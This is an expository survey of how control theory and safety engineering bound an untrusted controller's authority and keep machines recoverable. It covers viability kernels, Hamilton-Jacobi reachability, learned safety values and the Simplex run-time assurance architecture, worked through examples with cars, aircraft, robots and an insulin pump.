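# Bounded Authority and Recoverability: Ideas from Control Theory and Safety Engineering for Autonomous Systems

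## What does it mean to bound a system's authority and keep it recoverable?

Engineers bound a controller's authority and keep the machine recoverable when they must use a controller they cannot fully trust. Bounding authority means limiting how far, how fast or for how long the controller can move the machine. Keeping the machine recoverable means keeping it where some available action, often a simple one such as braking, can still prevent harm. Both ideas belong to control theory, the mathematics of steering things that change over time, and to safety engineering. The untrusted controller may be a program too complicated to check, a neural network or a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. The pump must be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

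### The feedback loop and its limits

Most controllers work in a loop. A sensor measures what the system is doing, the controller compares the measurement with what the system should be doing and computes a correction, and an actuator such as a motor, a valve or a brake applies it. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. Åström and Murray (2006) illustrate this with the thermostat and cruise control. When a car on cruise control slows on a hill, the controller opens the throttle. The hill is a disturbance, an influence on the system that does not come from the controller.

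A system's state consists of the quantities that, together with future commands and disturbances, determine what it will do. Åström and Murray trace the idea to Newton's mechanics, where the planets' present positions and velocities are enough to predict their motion, without any knowledge of their past. The state of a car on a straight road is its position and speed.

A driver can lose the chance to avoid a crash before it happens, because pressing a pedal does not change a car's speed at once. If a car could stop instantly, the driver could wait until just before contact to brake, and any car that had not yet crashed would be safe. Real actuators are limited, and in the simplest control laws in Åström and Murray's book, the controller's output has a maximum and a minimum, so beyond a certain error, a larger error produces no larger correction. Control authority is what the controller can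 achieve within such limits.

Some of the limits are physical, such as the grip of a tyre. Engineers add others by "clamping" the command, which replaces any value above the permitted maximum with the maximum and any value below the minimum with the minimum. A lorry's speed limiter and a morphine pump's cap on the dose per hour are both limits of this second kind.

Three more terms come from safety engineering. NASA (2018) defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions with the potential to cause harm. An interlock is a mechanism that prevents two conditions from holding at once, such as a lift moving and its door being open. A fail-safe state is one the system can safely stay in after something has broken. For a lift or a car this is usually standstill, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

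### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its speed is v, the wall is a distance d away, and the brakes can slow the car by at most b. At full braking it needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over those seconds is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) before it stands still. The brakes can save the car only if

d ≥ v²/(2b).

Let b be 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and let the wall be 45 m away. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the room to spare disappears quickly:

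| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance to spare | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 39 m | 3.9 s |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | 1.0 s |
| 25 m/s | 39 m | 6 m | 0.2 s |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 11 m too few | none |

The last column assumes that the driver holds the speed until the final moment and that the brakes then bite immediately.

At 30 m/s the car can no longer avoid the wall, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. It will reach the wall in about a second and a half if nobody brakes, and a little later if somebody does. Until then, a monitor that checks only for contact with the wall would detect no problem. Engineers therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which no harm has yet occurred, which here means every state in which the car has not reached the wall. The recoverable set contains only the states from which some available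 control keeps the system out of harm from then on, which here means the states that satisfy the inequality. The recoverable set lies inside the constraint set and is nearly always smaller.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a more extreme version of the same example, in which a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still inside the constraint set. With the brakes assumed here, it would need about 125 m to stop. They call states inside the constraint set but outside the recoverable set "inevitable collision" states. Like much of the literature, they call the recoverable set the safe set.

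"Lost" means only that a collision is certain. A driver who brakes fully from 30 m/s still hits the wall at about 13 m/s, but with a fifth of the original energy, so braking is still very useful. Whether a state is lost depends on the brakes as much as on the car's position and speed. A wet road might halve b to 4 m/s², in which case a car at 20 m/s would need 50 m to stop and would also be lost at 45 m from the wall. For a car and a wall, one line of algebra gives the boundary between recoverable and lost states, but for most machines engineers have to approximate it by computation.

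### Authority and margin

A recovery margin is how far a state lies inside the recoverable set. The car at 20 m/s has a margin of 20 m, or 1.0 s. The margin can also be expressed as speed, since the car could be going 6.8 m/s faster and still stop, or as braking, since it needs only 4.4 m/s² of the 8 it has. The choice of unit matters because 20 m to spare gives a driver one second at 20 m/s but four seconds at 5 m/s, so time is the better measure of whether a sleepy human can react. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives when the pilot does not, uses time for this reason. Hobbs and colleagues explain that its "time available" is zero at the point where the pull-up would just scrape the ground.

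Control authority affects this margin in two ways. Stronger brakes enlarge the recoverable set, but a stronger engine uses up the margin sooner if the controller accelerates when it should not. If the controller of the car at 20 m/s wrongly opens the throttle and the engine delivers 4 m/s², the last moment to brake comes after 0.63 s instead of 1.0 s. With the engine limited to 2 m/s², it comes after 0.77 s. The limit adds 0.14 s, which is long enough for a computer to act but too short to help a human driver.

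But no fixed limit of this kind keeps the car from hitting the wall. A car limited to 5 m/s can still hit it after nine seconds if nobody brakes. A bound on authority makes errors slower or smaller, and in some systems that is enough. If a morphine pump's hourly cap is low enough, no sequence of button presses is lethal, and the pump needs no information about the patient's condition. The hard part is choosing that cap for patients who differ in weight and tolerance. Where errors accumulate, as they do when a car keeps moving toward a wall, the bound has to depend on the system's state. Rearranging the inequality gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2bd). This is 26.8 m/s at 45 m from the wall, 20 m/s at 25 m, and zero at the wall itself.

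How much authority the driver or program has depends on whether the car will remain recoverable. It may do anything while the car is far from the wall, but at the edge of the recoverable set it may take only actions that keep the car recoverable. A safety filter enforces this kind of rule. It consists of a monitor that watches the state, a backup controller that can brake, and a rule for deciding when the backup takes over from the primary controller, which pursues the task. In Hobbs and colleagues' formulation, the filter passes the primary controller's command through unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe command.

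### Reversible and recoverable

An action is reversible if the earlier state can be restored afterwards. Reversibility does not imply recoverability, or the reverse, but people often treat them as the same thing because an action that can be undone sounds like one that cannot do lasting damage.

Suppose the car has no reverse gear and rolls at 20 m/s from 45 m to 30 m from the wall. It can never regain those 15 m, but it needs only 25 m to stop, so it is still recoverable, with a smaller margin. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that manoeuvres near another and must neither come too close nor run out of fuel. They treat the remaining fuel as part of the state, and every firing of the thrusters permanently lowers it. The craft can therefore never return to a state it had before a firing, and a rule against irreversible steps would forbid it to manoeuvre at all. Yet it can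 remain safe indefinitely, because it can follow certain elliptical paths around the other craft with its engines off. It is recoverable as long as it has enough fuel to reach one of these paths safely.

A reversible action can also cause harm that cannot be undone. Suppose a faulty program disables the car's brakes at 20 m/s, 45 m from the wall, and enables them again two seconds later. The brakes are fully restored, but the car has covered 40 m. With 5 m left, it will hit the wall at nearly 18 m/s even with the brakes working. Similarly, a lift door that opens between floors can close again, but a passenger may already have stepped through it and fallen. In both cases the action is reversible for the component it changed, but not for the larger system, where the harm occurs. Calling an action reversible therefore means drawing a boundary around part of the world and assuming that nothing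 important happens outside it before the action is reversed.

Reversibility still matters when a system is recoverable, because engineers work out the recoverable set from a model that may be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that when the real system departs significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model no longer hold. A wrong value for b, for example, puts the boundary in the wrong place. If the last step was reversible and the error is found in time, the system can go back to where it was, but after an irreversible step it has only the margin that is left. Irreversible steps therefore call for a larger margin or more confidence in the model, and much of engineering practice consists of choosing between the two.

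### From fault tolerance to run-time assurance

Part of this approach comes from methods for keeping software working despite its bugs. Sha describes an older technique, the recovery block, in which a system checks a program's output before using it. In his example, a fast, unverified program sorts a list and a small trusted routine checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. For machines in the physical world, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking instead whether the command would leave the machine in a state that a simple, trusted controller can still handle. If so, the system accepts the command without knowing whether it is correct. This is the principle of the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance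 Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier, and which Sha presented to a wide readership in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". He found the principle already in use in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to fly the aircraft only where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

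Engineers now use the term run-time assurance for enforcing safety with a filter while the system operates, instead of verifying the primary controller beforehand. According to Hobbs and colleagues, many fields invented the practice independently, under names such as sandboxing, emergency braking and active safety. It appeals to engineers today largely because it makes certification easier. Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody knows how to produce such evidence for a large neural network. A small filter is easier to check, and the check stays valid when someone retrains the network behind it. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft on this basis. Hobbs and colleagues advocate the approach but do not recommend it everywhere. A filter adds cost,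 parts that can fail and openings for an attacker, and they advise using a simple controller instead where one would do the job. They also maintain that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller when they use a filter.

The method is also still applied to human drivers. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a filter for people driving cars at the limits of handling, where a state has many more components than position and speed. Exact methods for finding the recoverable set become unworkable as the number of components grows, so the filter learns an approximation of the set's boundary.

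## How can engineers work out which states are still recoverable?

The stopping-distance formula works for a car approaching a wall. For an aircraft in gusty wind or a robot walking among people, engineers need a definition of the recoverable set that applies to any machine, and a way to compute or approximate it.

### Invariant sets and the viability kernel

The definition starts from forward invariant sets. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if every path that starts in the set stays in it while that controller acts. For example, the set of states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall is forward invariant under a controller that keeps the brakes on. The constraint set is not forward invariant under any controller, because a car travelling at 30 m/s, 45 m from the wall, will leave the set whatever the driver does.

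A set is control invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant within the actuators' limits. If the set also lies inside the constraint set, a system that starts in it can be kept within its constraints indefinitely. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot cannot check infinitely many future moments one by one. With an invariant set, it only has to make sure at each step that the next state is still in the set.

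Finding some control invariant set is easy, since a robot that never moves never collides with a fixed obstacle. Hsu and his co-authors note that customers might not accept such a robot, and they recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Engineers therefore want the largest set they can get. The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, so the constraint set contains a single largest one, which is the recoverable set. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel, after viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded in 1976 to study how systems, including biological and social ones, can persist under constraints.

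### A value for every state

It helps to give each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(x) be the distance to failure in state x. For the car this is the distance to the wall, and it becomes negative beyond the wall. The safety value function is

V(x) = max over controls of (min over time of ℓ).

V is the closest the car ever comes to the wall if the driver does the best possible thing from now on. Some control avoids the crash exactly when V is zero or more, so the recoverable set is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0.

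No control can stop the car in less than its stopping distance, v²/(2b), and full braking stops it in exactly that. The closest approach is therefore

V = d − v²/(2b),

and V ≥ 0 is the familiar condition for being able to stop. V is thus the recovery margin in metres: 45 m from the wall, it is 20 m for the car at 20 m/s and −11 m for the lost car at 30 m/s.

For most machines nobody can write V down directly, but a computer can build it up step by step. The closest future approach is either the distance now or the closest approach from the next state onwards. If x′ is the state one time step later, then

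V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over controls of V(x′) }.

This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed this style of calculation in the 1950s. The computer starts with V = ℓ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, extending the calculation one step further into the future with each pass. For the car at 30 m/s, with one-second steps, the value starts at 45 m and becomes 19 m, 1 m, −9 m and finally −11 m.

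After two passes the value is still positive, although the car can no longer recover. A value function computed for a finite horizon guarantees safety only up to that horizon, so *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) calls the resulting set a finite-horizon viability kernel. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead uses converged values, which don't change with further passes and guarantee safety for any length of time.

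### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, and the method of solving it is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. If f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under control u, and ∇V is the gradient of V, the equation is

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) }.

At least one of the two terms must be zero in every state. When the first is zero, the closest approach is happening now. When the second is zero, the closest approach lies ahead, and V stays constant as long as the controller acts optimally.

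The car shows what the second term measures. V changes because the car approaches the wall and because its stopping distance changes with its speed. If a is the acceleration, negative when braking, then

dV/dt = −v(1 + a/b).

Under full braking, a equals −b, so V does not change. At a steady 20 m/s, the car loses 20 m of margin per second, so its 20 m margin lasts one second. If the throttle is wrongly open and the car accelerates at 4 m/s², the loss starts at 30 m per second and grows. A backup controller can therefore choose the command that makes V fall most slowly or rise fastest. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, describes the size of V as a safety margin and its gradient as the locally best evasive direction.

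The method can also allow for influences that nobody can predict. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat them as the moves of an opponent who tries to make the system fail. The value function becomes

V(x) = min over disturbance strategies of (max over controls of (min over time of ℓ)).

The opponent can respond to each command the instant the controller gives it, but cannot anticipate later ones. Wind can be treated as such an opponent, even though real wind does not respond to a pilot, because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible wind for whatever the pilot does. In one example, the opponent is a second aircraft, and failure means coming within five miles of it.

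Suppose that oil on the road could reduce the car's braking by up to 2 m/s² at any moment. In the worst case the full loss lasts for the whole stop, and V becomes d − v²/12. At 20 m/s the margin shrinks from 20 m on a clean road to 12 m. At 25 m/s a margin of 6 m becomes a shortfall of 7 m. The guarantee covers every disturbance within the assumed bounds and none outside them. Hsu, Hu and Fisac contrast this with probabilistic guarantees, which allow a small probability of failure. They find probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that the rare events such guarantees leave out may be the ones that matter for a self-driving car.

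The standard way to solve the equation is to store V at the points of a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car and wall example, which has two variables, needs 10,000 values. A model with four variables needs 100 million, which a laptop can store. With six variables the grid has a trillion points and takes about 8 terabytes, and with eight it is ten thousand times larger. Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

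Engineers can sometimes split a machine into smaller subsystems and solve each separately. Bansal and colleagues report sets computed this way for models of quadrotor drones with six and ten variables. Where an exact split is impossible, engineers can treat some of the variables as disturbances, which preserves the guarantee but can underestimate the recoverable set. According to the dissertation on robot navigation, the function ℓ encodes the obstacles, so each solution applies to only one environment. Some methods compute V in advance for a range of obstacle positions, but every quantity that may vary requires more computation.

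### Regions of attraction

A much older method needs no grid, but it does not try to find the largest set of recoverable states. The engineer chooses one controller and looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that falls along every path the controller produces until the system comes to rest. Because this quantity only falls, a path that starts inside one of its contours stays inside. The area within the contour is therefore forward invariant, and it is safe if it fits inside the constraint set. The states from which the controller brings the system to rest are called the region of attraction.

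Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a double integrator, a system whose controller sets its acceleration directly, such as a spacecraft moving in a straight line. Its position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, and the controller commands the acceleration −x₁ − x₂, which works like a spring with a damper. Their Lyapunov function is

1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

As long as the thruster delivers what the controller commands, this function changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest. The ellipse where it equals 1 fits inside the permitted square, so every state in the ellipse is safe.

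The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the ellipse covers only 69% of the square. A controller that made the best use of accelerations between −1 and 1 could keep the system safe starting from any state in 92% of the square. The method never classifies an unrecoverable state as recoverable, but it leaves out many recoverable ones. For complicated machines, finding a Lyapunov function at all is often difficult.

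Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain why such sets tend to be small. The usual quadratic functions produce only symmetric, convex regions, and a single function for all operating conditions must fit the worst of them. They instead build the set while the machine runs, from pieces certified in advance. For a wheeled robot that follows a path, they first certify a small core region with a method related to Lyapunov's. They then compute where all paths from the surrounding states lead and add the states whose paths provably reach the core. They repeat this for different ranges of operating conditions, and the robot assembles the pieces that fit its current situation.

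The software that uses these sets to switch controllers took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands. The safety argument still depends on proofs made at design time. The robot's error state has only two components, its sideways distance from the path and its error in heading, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the method's speed than of its ability to handle machines with larger error states.

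### Simulating the backup controller

A machine can test its current state without a map of all recoverable states by simulating what would happen if the backup controller took over now. The state passes if the simulated path stays in the constraint set and ends in a backup set, a region where the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, the backup is full braking, and the backup set is all the states in which the car is stationary in front of the wall. For an aeroplane, the backup set might be a circle it can fly without hitting anything.

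The states that pass form an implicit set, so called because no formula or table describes its boundary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that this set is control invariant. If a state passes, the states further along its simulated path pass too, because they lead to the same backup set and the machine can remain there. Simulating further ahead enlarges the implicit set, so engineers can use a small, easily found backup set to certify a much larger one.

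Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe a trade-off between two ways of defining the set of recoverable states. Engineers can calculate an explicit set, which has a known formula, entirely in advance, but with an implicit set the machine has to test each state as it runs.

Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches on the double integrator. The object started at rest, 1.75 units from an obstacle, and the primary controller commanded full thrust towards it. With equal thrust available in both directions, the thrust must reverse by the halfway point, where the speed is 1.32, to avoid a collision. The explicit filters used the formula −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0, where x₁ is the position, negative in front of the obstacle, and x₂ is the velocity. This is the car's condition with b set to 1 and both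 sides doubled. The implicit filters relied on simulated backup paths instead of a formula for the boundary.

The implicit and explicit approaches were each tested in a filter that switches abruptly to the backup and in one that corrects the command gradually with a control barrier function. The two approaches behaved almost identically. They differed mainly in preparation, since the explicit approach needs a large invariant set, while the implicit one needs a backup controller and a small backup set.

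The implicit method does well in this test because full thrust away from the obstacle is the best possible response, so the simulation misses almost no recoverable states. With a weaker backup it would miss more. If the car's backup braked at only 4 m/s², the test would reject a car at 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, although full braking could still save it. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an object moving past a disc in two dimensions. Their model has only four variables, so the true viability kernel can be computed on a grid for comparison. The primary controller follows a line on one side of the disc, while the backup controller always heads for a line on the other side. Filters that assumed an immediate or nearly immediate switch to this backup rejected many states from which the object could safely have carried on and switched later.

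In return, the method can handle larger models. Kim and colleagues also simulated a car with eight variables, including tyre forces. A full grid for this model would have ten thousand trillion points, but their filters took only about 3 ms on average to choose between the primary and backup controllers.

The guarantee still depends on the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues note that a computer checks the path only at separate moments, so the path could leave the constraint set between checks. Smaller time steps or an extra buffer can deal with this. Long simulations are also more sensitive to noise.

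### Learned value functions

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates from experience, can approximate V for machines with far too many variables for a grid. But the Bellman equation for V can have more than one solution. For example, if no state has a distance below −100 m, assigning a value of −100 m to every state satisfies the equation exactly. A program that starts from these wrong values will not correct them by applying the equation.

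Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the usual remedy, which Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. It adds a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over controls of V(x′) }.

We can read this as a run that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The absurd answer no longer works, because for a car 45 m from the wall the right-hand side gives 45(1 − γ) − 100γ, which is more than −100. Each pass now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction, so repeated passes lead to a single solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version with a worst-case disturbance.

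The discount makes the values too optimistic because it treats the run as if it might end before a crash happens. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.95, the car that can no longer stop in time at 30 m/s gets a value of about +13 m, as if it could stop easily. With γ = 0.99 it gets about −5 m, which is still above the true value of −11 m. Engineers therefore increase γ towards 1 during training.

When the system must also reach a target, the error is in the opposite direction. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the exact discounted solution never includes a state from which the task is impossible. A run that ends early counts as a failure because it has not reached its target.

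Such results describe the exact solution of the equation, which a neural network trained on examples only approximates. The network may be wrong in states missing from its training data, so the guarantee is lost unless someone verifies the result separately. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) addresses this problem for DeepReach, which uses a neural network to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) instead constructs safe sets from recorded paths. Its basic guarantee covers a finite time horizon.

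Chen and colleagues measured how large the errors of learned values can be on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They learned the value of one fixed walking controller. A negative verdict therefore meant that this controller would fail, even if a better one might have saved the robot. The usual training updates each value from the next state only, so information about a fall spreads backwards one step at a time. Their method instead uses the worst reading over a random number of steps, about 100 on average. They trained both in simulation and then also tested them on a real robot, which they pushed or threw balls at. The table gives the share of states wrongly labelled safe among those from which the robot went on to fail:

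| Task | One-step, simulated | Multi-step, simulated | One-step, real robot | Multi-step, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing on flat ground | 49% | 0.2% | 45% | 20% |
| Avoiding balls | 60% | 6% | 72% | 31% |

The new method was much better everywhere, but its near-perfect score for balance did not carry over to the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest noisy sensor readings as one cause. Their ideal for comparison, a network trained directly on the outcomes of the simulated runs, also mislabelled 20% and 23% of such states on the real robot. Much of the remaining error therefore seems to come from moving from simulation to the real robot, and a better training rule alone would not remove it.

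## How can a simple controller supervise one that cannot be verified?

Once engineers know which states are recoverable, they can let an untrusted controller run a machine and override it only when the machine is about to leave those states. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s to make software upgrades safer.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The software change was small, but the technician who had written the code was gone, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production at a cost of thousands of dollars. The factory never made the improvement. The standard protection for critical systems, running the same program on several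 computers and taking a majority vote, does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones however good the new version is, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

Sha and colleagues proposed running different controllers side by side and requiring only that each satisfy the same safety limits. They compared this to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks, which work differently but both keep the passengers alive.

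### The Simplex architecture step by step

A Simplex system has a primary controller that nobody has verified, a backup controller that somebody has, and a decision module that chooses between them. The engineers also know a set of states from which this particular backup keeps the machine safe. For a car whose backup brakes fully, this is the whole recoverable set. A weaker backup has a smaller one. The system then repeats four steps, typically many times a second:

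1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state in which this command would leave the machine at the end of the time step.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the machine carries out the backup's command instead.

Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall, the primary controller holds its speed at 20 m/s, and the decision module acts ten times a second. The car covers 2 m per step. After ten steps it is 25 m from the wall, exactly its stopping distance. An eleventh step would leave it 23 m away, so the decision module rejects the command and the backup stops the car just at the wall. A module that tested the present state instead of the next one would have allowed the eleventh step, because the car can still stop from 25 m. The car would then have hit the wall at nearly 6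 m/s.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) lists three ways to carry out the test. If the machine's behaviour is fully predictable, the module can simulate a single step. If it is not, the module can compute every state the machine might reach within the step and check them all. Third, the module can shrink the backup's set by the most that any command could change the state in one step, and switch to the backup as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. This third method takes very little computation, but it stops some commands that would have been harmless.

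### Why the proof leaves out the primary controller

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe. If the decision module accepts the primary controller's command, the next state is also recoverable, because the module checks this before accepting. If the module rejects the command, the backup acts, and the engineers have already proved that the backup keeps the machine in recoverable states. The next state is therefore recoverable either way, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

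The argument doesn't depend on any property of the primary controller, so it holds even if that controller produces its commands at random. Sha makes the same point about his sorting program, in which a trusted routine checks the output of an untrusted one. The system would still sort correctly if a person did the untrusted part.

But the proof does assume that the machine starts in the set, that its sensors report the state correctly, and that the model predicts the next state well enough. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must always run on time. One of his suggestions is to build the backup into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it.

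Proving that the backup is safe can also be much harder than its simplicity suggests. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, observe that the original papers and many recent ones assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule. A proof for unlimited time must show that the backup eventually leads only to states the analysis has already covered. The analysis slightly overestimates the set of reachable states at each step, and these errors can accumulate until the proof fails. Even when the proof succeeds, the errors can make the set of states proven safe so small that the backup takes over unnecessarily.

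Their remedy is to extend the set while the machine runs. When the primary controller proposes a command that would leave the known set, the backup takes over as usual, and the computer analyses the state the command would have led to. If it can prove that the backup is safe there, it adds that state and the ones that follow from it to the set, and the decision module will allow the command next time. If the proof fails, the computer looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known set and adds it to the backup as a patch. A given primary controller tends to revisit the same states, so the computer needs fewer new proofs over time.

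Another difficulty is that a machine with several controllers may need to switch more than one of them to a backup at the same time. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* illustrates this with a small rover. One component chooses the rover's destinations and another steers, and each has its own primary and backup controllers. When the battery runs low, the first component's backup sends the rover to the last power station it visited. The battery threshold assumes that the way back takes no more energy than the rover has used since leaving that station. Only the steering component's backup guarantees this, so both components have to switch together, or the rover may run out of power on the way to the station.

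### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

Some of the best controllers for emergencies cannot be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) makes it possible to use one as the backup. The system checks each plan the backup produces instead of relying on a proof that the backup always works.

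At every step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a sequence of commands. For the car, this might be "hold the speed for a tenth of a second, then brake until stationary". The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards. The module stores an accepted sequence and carries out its first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the sequence already stored.

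The induction is now on the stored plan. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow even if both controllers are faulty. A module that rejected every new plan would be just as safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives the conditions for the primary controller to keep full control. Its commands must always leave some safe plan available, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan.

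Researchers tested the design in simulation, first with robots that started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, and the researchers made them unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; any distance below 1.7 counted as a collision. In a version with seven robots, allowing for sensor errors or disturbances took only about 2 ms per check.

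The second test used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. The aircraft started on a circle at the same altitude and flew towards its centre, where they would have collided. The backup consisted of neural networks that compress the enormous lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu issues its advice for pairs of aircraft, so each aircraft ran a copy against every other one and followed the advice concerning the nearest threat. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet. The table gives the closest approach between any two aircraft:

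| Number of aircraft | Networks used directly | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened much less. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic formed a kind of roundabout that nobody had programmed.

The smallest separations are barely above the required minimum because the filter lets the primary controller use nearly all the available room. This is harmless in a simulation that uses the same aircraft model as the check. Real aircraft would not match the model exactly, so the 1,500 feet would have to allow for the model's errors. The check could also be too slow. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a one-minute plan for fifteen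 aircraft would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. A late check is not dangerous in this design, but it leaves the aircraft flying an old plan.

### Giving control back

A backup that has taken over must eventually give control back, or the machine will never finish its task. In the early versions of Simplex, a primary controller that had proposed an unsafe command stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. But if the backup returns control as soon as the danger is over, the primary controller may cause the same danger again, and the machine may switch back and forth between the two controllers.

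Phan and colleagues return control to the primary controller automatically, but under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away. They demonstrate this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and maximum braking of 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the backup takes over when the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 m. This distance includes 0.2 m for braking, another 0.2 m for safety and a small allowance for gaps between the sensors. The primary controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, so it is guaranteed several steps before the backup can intervene again. For other machines, the researchers simulate the primary controller for a number of steps and return control if it would not trigger the backup in that time.

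Their primary controller is a neural network, and they use the interventions to improve it. While the backup controller drives the rover, the network continues to propose commands, which the rover does not execute. A simulator computes where each command would have led, and a learning program penalises those from which the rover could not have recovered. Retraining the network does not affect the safety proof, because the proof never relied on the network.

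The backup intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs across a field of obstacles, which provided about 71,000 training updates. In tests without the backup from the same 1,000 starting points, retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The 71,000 updates achieved more than three million further steps of ordinary training, plausibly because they came from situations the rover actually got into. However, the obstacles were the same throughout, so the results provide little evidence of how the retrained network would do elsewhere.

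The researchers also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The device cannot remove excess insulin, so the backup can only turn the pump off. The decision module therefore has to stop a dose before the patient's blood sugar is bound to fall too low. They deliberately undertrained the first network, and without its backup it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none.

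One of their experiments is relevant to any filter used during training. They trained networks to balance a pole. When a network proposed an unrecoverable command, they either replaced it with the backup's command and let the network learn from the replacement, or let the network learn from its own command with a large penalty. After a million steps, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 tests, while those trained with penalties never did. A filter that corrects a learner's mistakes without penalizing them can therefore produce a controller that depends on the filter.

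### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

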